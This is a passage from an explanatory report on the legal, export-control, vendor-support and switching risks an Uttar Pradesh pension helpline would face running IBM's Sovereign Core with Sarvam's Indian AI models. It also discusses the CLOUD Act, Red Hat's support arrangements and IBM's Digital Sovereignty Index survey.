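A support desk might not count as a remote computing service, but the uploaded files might still be obtainable, because prosecutors can also demand a company's records with an ordinary subpoena. In a 1984 case that Hemmings and colleagues discuss, an American appeals court backed a subpoena served on the Miami branch of a Canadian bank, the Bank of Nova Scotia, for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua.

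American law limits investigators' access to Indian pension files. To get the contents of communications with a warrant, they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a particular crime. If disclosure would break Indian law, an American court can weigh the two countries' interests. The Justice Department also advises prosecutors to ask an organisation for its own data, where practical, before going to its provider. That advice allows exceptions, and the department wrote its paper to defend the CLOUD Act. American intelligence agencies work under other laws, which the act doesn't restrict.

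Encryption can protect data even when IBM runs the machines. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported IBM's position that a cloud provider should be unable to read customers' data even when a government asks for it. IBM sells a service on its own cloud in which only the customer controls the encryption keys. The Act gives investigators no new power to make providers decrypt data. But an administrator with enough access to a running server might be able to see a caller's words while the model is processing them.

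Even an Indian supplier may be subject to American jurisdiction, which the Justice Department says can extend to foreign companies with sufficient business ties to the United States. Nvidia's small stake in Sarvam wouldn't by itself give Nvidia control of Sarvam's data. But if a department ran Sarvam's speech models in an Amazon cloud account, it would be using an Indian model on an American provider's computers, and the Act plainly covers companies like Amazon.

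### Export controls

Foreign governments can also use export controls to stop goods, software or services from leaving their countries. Even if an Indian department keeps every recording in Lucknow, these controls could prevent it from buying chips or downloading a security update.

The US government used these powers on AI models in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Business Today names the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and says the restrictions covered non-US individuals. If a helpline with 100,000 calls a day had relied on one of those models and had no substitute, 1.9 million calls would have gone unanswered over the 19 days.

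Anthropic's customers use models that run on computers they don't control, so they lose access when the service stops. With Sovereign Core and Sarvam 105B, the department would have copies on its own disks. A similar order could stop IBM and Red Hat from renewing contracts, answering support calls or releasing new versions to India, but it wouldn't delete the installed copies. American export rules also generally don't cover software that anyone can already download for free, so OKD and vLLM should remain available.

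Licence checks could still put installed software at risk. If Sovereign Core stopped working when its licence expired, a ban on renewals would eventually shut it down. A department could test for this by setting the clock forward a year on a spare installation with no internet connection. Some failures might come from expired security certificates, which local staff can usually renew and should be able to distinguish from licence problems.

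Shah considers it unlikely that anyone would suddenly switch off chips that are already in India, because contracts protect them, but he doesn't rule out US restrictions delivered through software. An isolated department could refuse an update that contained such restrictions. Pareekh Jain, a technology analyst, is more concerned about losing access to future chips, updates and technical support, which seems the greater risk for a state helpline.

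India came close to such limits when the Biden administration placed it in the second tier of a proposed system for rationing advanced chips, which the Trump administration later dropped. According to Gajendra, in early 2026 the US let Nvidia sell a capable chip to China, but only with case-by-case licences, a cap on volume and a 25% share of each sale for the American government. Washington sees India as much friendlier than China, and nothing suggests that the US plans similar terms for India. But a department that expects to run a helpline for ten years will deal with several American administrations, any of which could change the terms.

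Gajendra contrasts chips with oil. India buys crude from about 40 countries, so it can switch suppliers, but the most advanced chips depend on one maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. He recommends that India use several suppliers where it can and build its own capacity where that is more realistic, such as in chip packaging. Uttar Pradesh's pension department can do little about this dependence except buy spares and choose models that run on more than one make of chip.

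### What support India gets

Red Hat offers Confirmed Sovereign Support, its premium service for customers with strict sovereignty requirements, in the United States and the European Union. It plans to extend the service to other regions but doesn't name India or give dates. An Indian department should therefore expect the standard "follow-the-sun" service, in which engineers in different time zones take over a case as their working day begins.

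If the pension helpline crashes and a technician in India sends Red Hat a diagnostic file, the file might pass between engineers in several countries before one of them finds the fault. Red Hat acknowledges in its technical account of the service that this arrangement sends diagnostic data across borders and can create a compliance gap. Red Hat also employs engineers in India, and one of them may well answer, but Red Hat doesn't promise this under its standard service.

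European customers who pay for the special service get more protection. Their diagnostic files stay in the region, and only vetted local engineers see them. If those engineers need help from colleagues elsewhere, they open a "mirror case", a second ticket with the sensitive details removed. Red Hat originally described the service as run by EU citizens, but it now has the looser requirement that engineers have the right to work in the EU.

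Even for customers in Europe, Red Hat keeps case comments and ticket details in a cloud service hosted in the United States. Only verified engineers in the customer's region can read them, but Red Hat still holds them and could have to disclose them under American law. So technicians should never put a pensioner's name in a case comment, whichever country the engineer is in.

An Indian department can copy some of these protections without waiting for Red Hat. Before sending a file, it can run *sos clean*, which Red Hat's engineers use to remove confidential details. The tool looks mainly for technical identifiers such as network addresses and machine names, so it would probably miss a name like "Sunita Devi" in a call transcript. The safest course is to keep transcripts out of the diagnostic logs.

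A large customer could also ask for a contract that requires support from within India and specifies where engineers work, where the supplier stores support tickets and who can approve a remote login. Sovereign Core includes software from both IBM and Red Hat, so these terms would have to cover both companies. IBM also plans to bring the platform to Yotta's cloud, which could be another way to get support from within India if Yotta's own engineers handled most faults and contacted the American companies only for the rest.

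### What IBM's sovereignty index measured

IBM's *Digital Sovereignty Index*, published on November 11, gives some evidence of how prepared large companies are for such problems. IBM surveyed 2,003 senior decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Saudi Arabia, India and Japan (Sugue, 2026, *IBM index finds most firms face digital sovereignty woes*). It also interviewed regulators, public officials and policy experts.

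The index covers AI, technology, operations and data. In each area, it assesses whether a company can show who was accountable, what happened, whether controls worked, how the company responded, why its decisions were justified and whether it could leave a provider. The answers are based on what evidence companies told IBM they have in a survey, not on an inspection.

Some of the gap between the 82% of respondents who were confident of proving control and the 26% of companies in the top tier may come from the scoring. The 82% is an average across separate questions, while the tier combines them, which makes it harder to reach. If 80% of companies had strong evidence on each of six questions, and the results were independent, only about 26% would have it on all six. IBM's scoring may not work exactly this way, but the gap alone doesn't show that 56% of companies are overconfident.

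The results on leaving a provider are more useful for an Indian buyer. *Digital sovereignty leaves enterprises chasing their own audit trails* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that only 33% of companies said they could fully and credibly demonstrate, in their most difficult incident, their ability to change provider, model or system while staying in business. Half cited untested controls, recovery arrangements or exit plans as a barrier to proving control. Government restrictions, including export controls and sanctions, had affected 30% of companies.

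Top-tier companies were also more likely to resolve their hardest incident without serious disruption (52%, compared with 22% of those still building their evidence). Good records may have helped, but well-run companies probably have both better records and fewer disasters, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

IBM has a commercial interest in these findings. It classifies the index's web page under Sovereign Core in its product codes, and invites readers to take an assessment to identify gaps in their own control. The survey also covers large companies, so it provides little direct evidence about a state pension office, which has different budgets and purchasing rules.

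### Replacing one partner and keeping the other

In a separate IBM study with Oxford Economics, 71% of 1,000 executives said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult.

If Uttar Pradesh wanted to keep Sarvam but drop IBM, it would first need a second platform, such as OKD or a supported product from another company, and enough spare machines to run both systems temporarily. Engineers would then copy the 105B model's files to the new platform and load them into vLLM. If the new inference service accepted requests in the same format as the old one, the helpline application would need little more than a new address and API key.

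The surrounding services take longer. Engineers have to recreate user accounts and permissions, move the encryption keys, reconnect the pension database and telephone gateway, and rebuild the compliance checks. They also need to export old logs and audit evidence in a format readable without IBM's software. Then they can move callers over one district at a time, keeping the old platform ready in case something breaks. A competent team might manage this in a few months, provided the state's licence lets it run Saaras and Bulbul on another platform.

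Replacing Sarvam while keeping IBM would involve less engineering and more testing. The state could choose another Indian developer, such as BharatGen, which already works with IBM and whose models IBM describes as "built entirely in India". An administrator would load the new language model into Sovereign Core's inference service, and the accounts, keys and logs would stay in place. The state could also keep its copy of 105B and replace only the speech models.

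Callers would notice if the state replaced the model. The new one may misunderstand a Bhojpuri expression that the old one handled, or use the pension lookup tool slightly differently. Programmers would have to adjust the instructions and check every connection. The state would need about 2,300 test calls per model in each language to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 86% to 83%. It would need fewer if it played the same recordings to both models. At ten minutes a call, officials would spend about 380 hours checking one model in one language.

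The speech models could be harder to replace than the language model, especially outside Hindi. A substitute might recognise Maithili well but have no suitable voice for replying in it, and callers used to speaking to one system may struggle with another. If the state keeps its test recordings and approved answers outside both suppliers' products, it can at least start comparing replacements as soon as it decides to leave.
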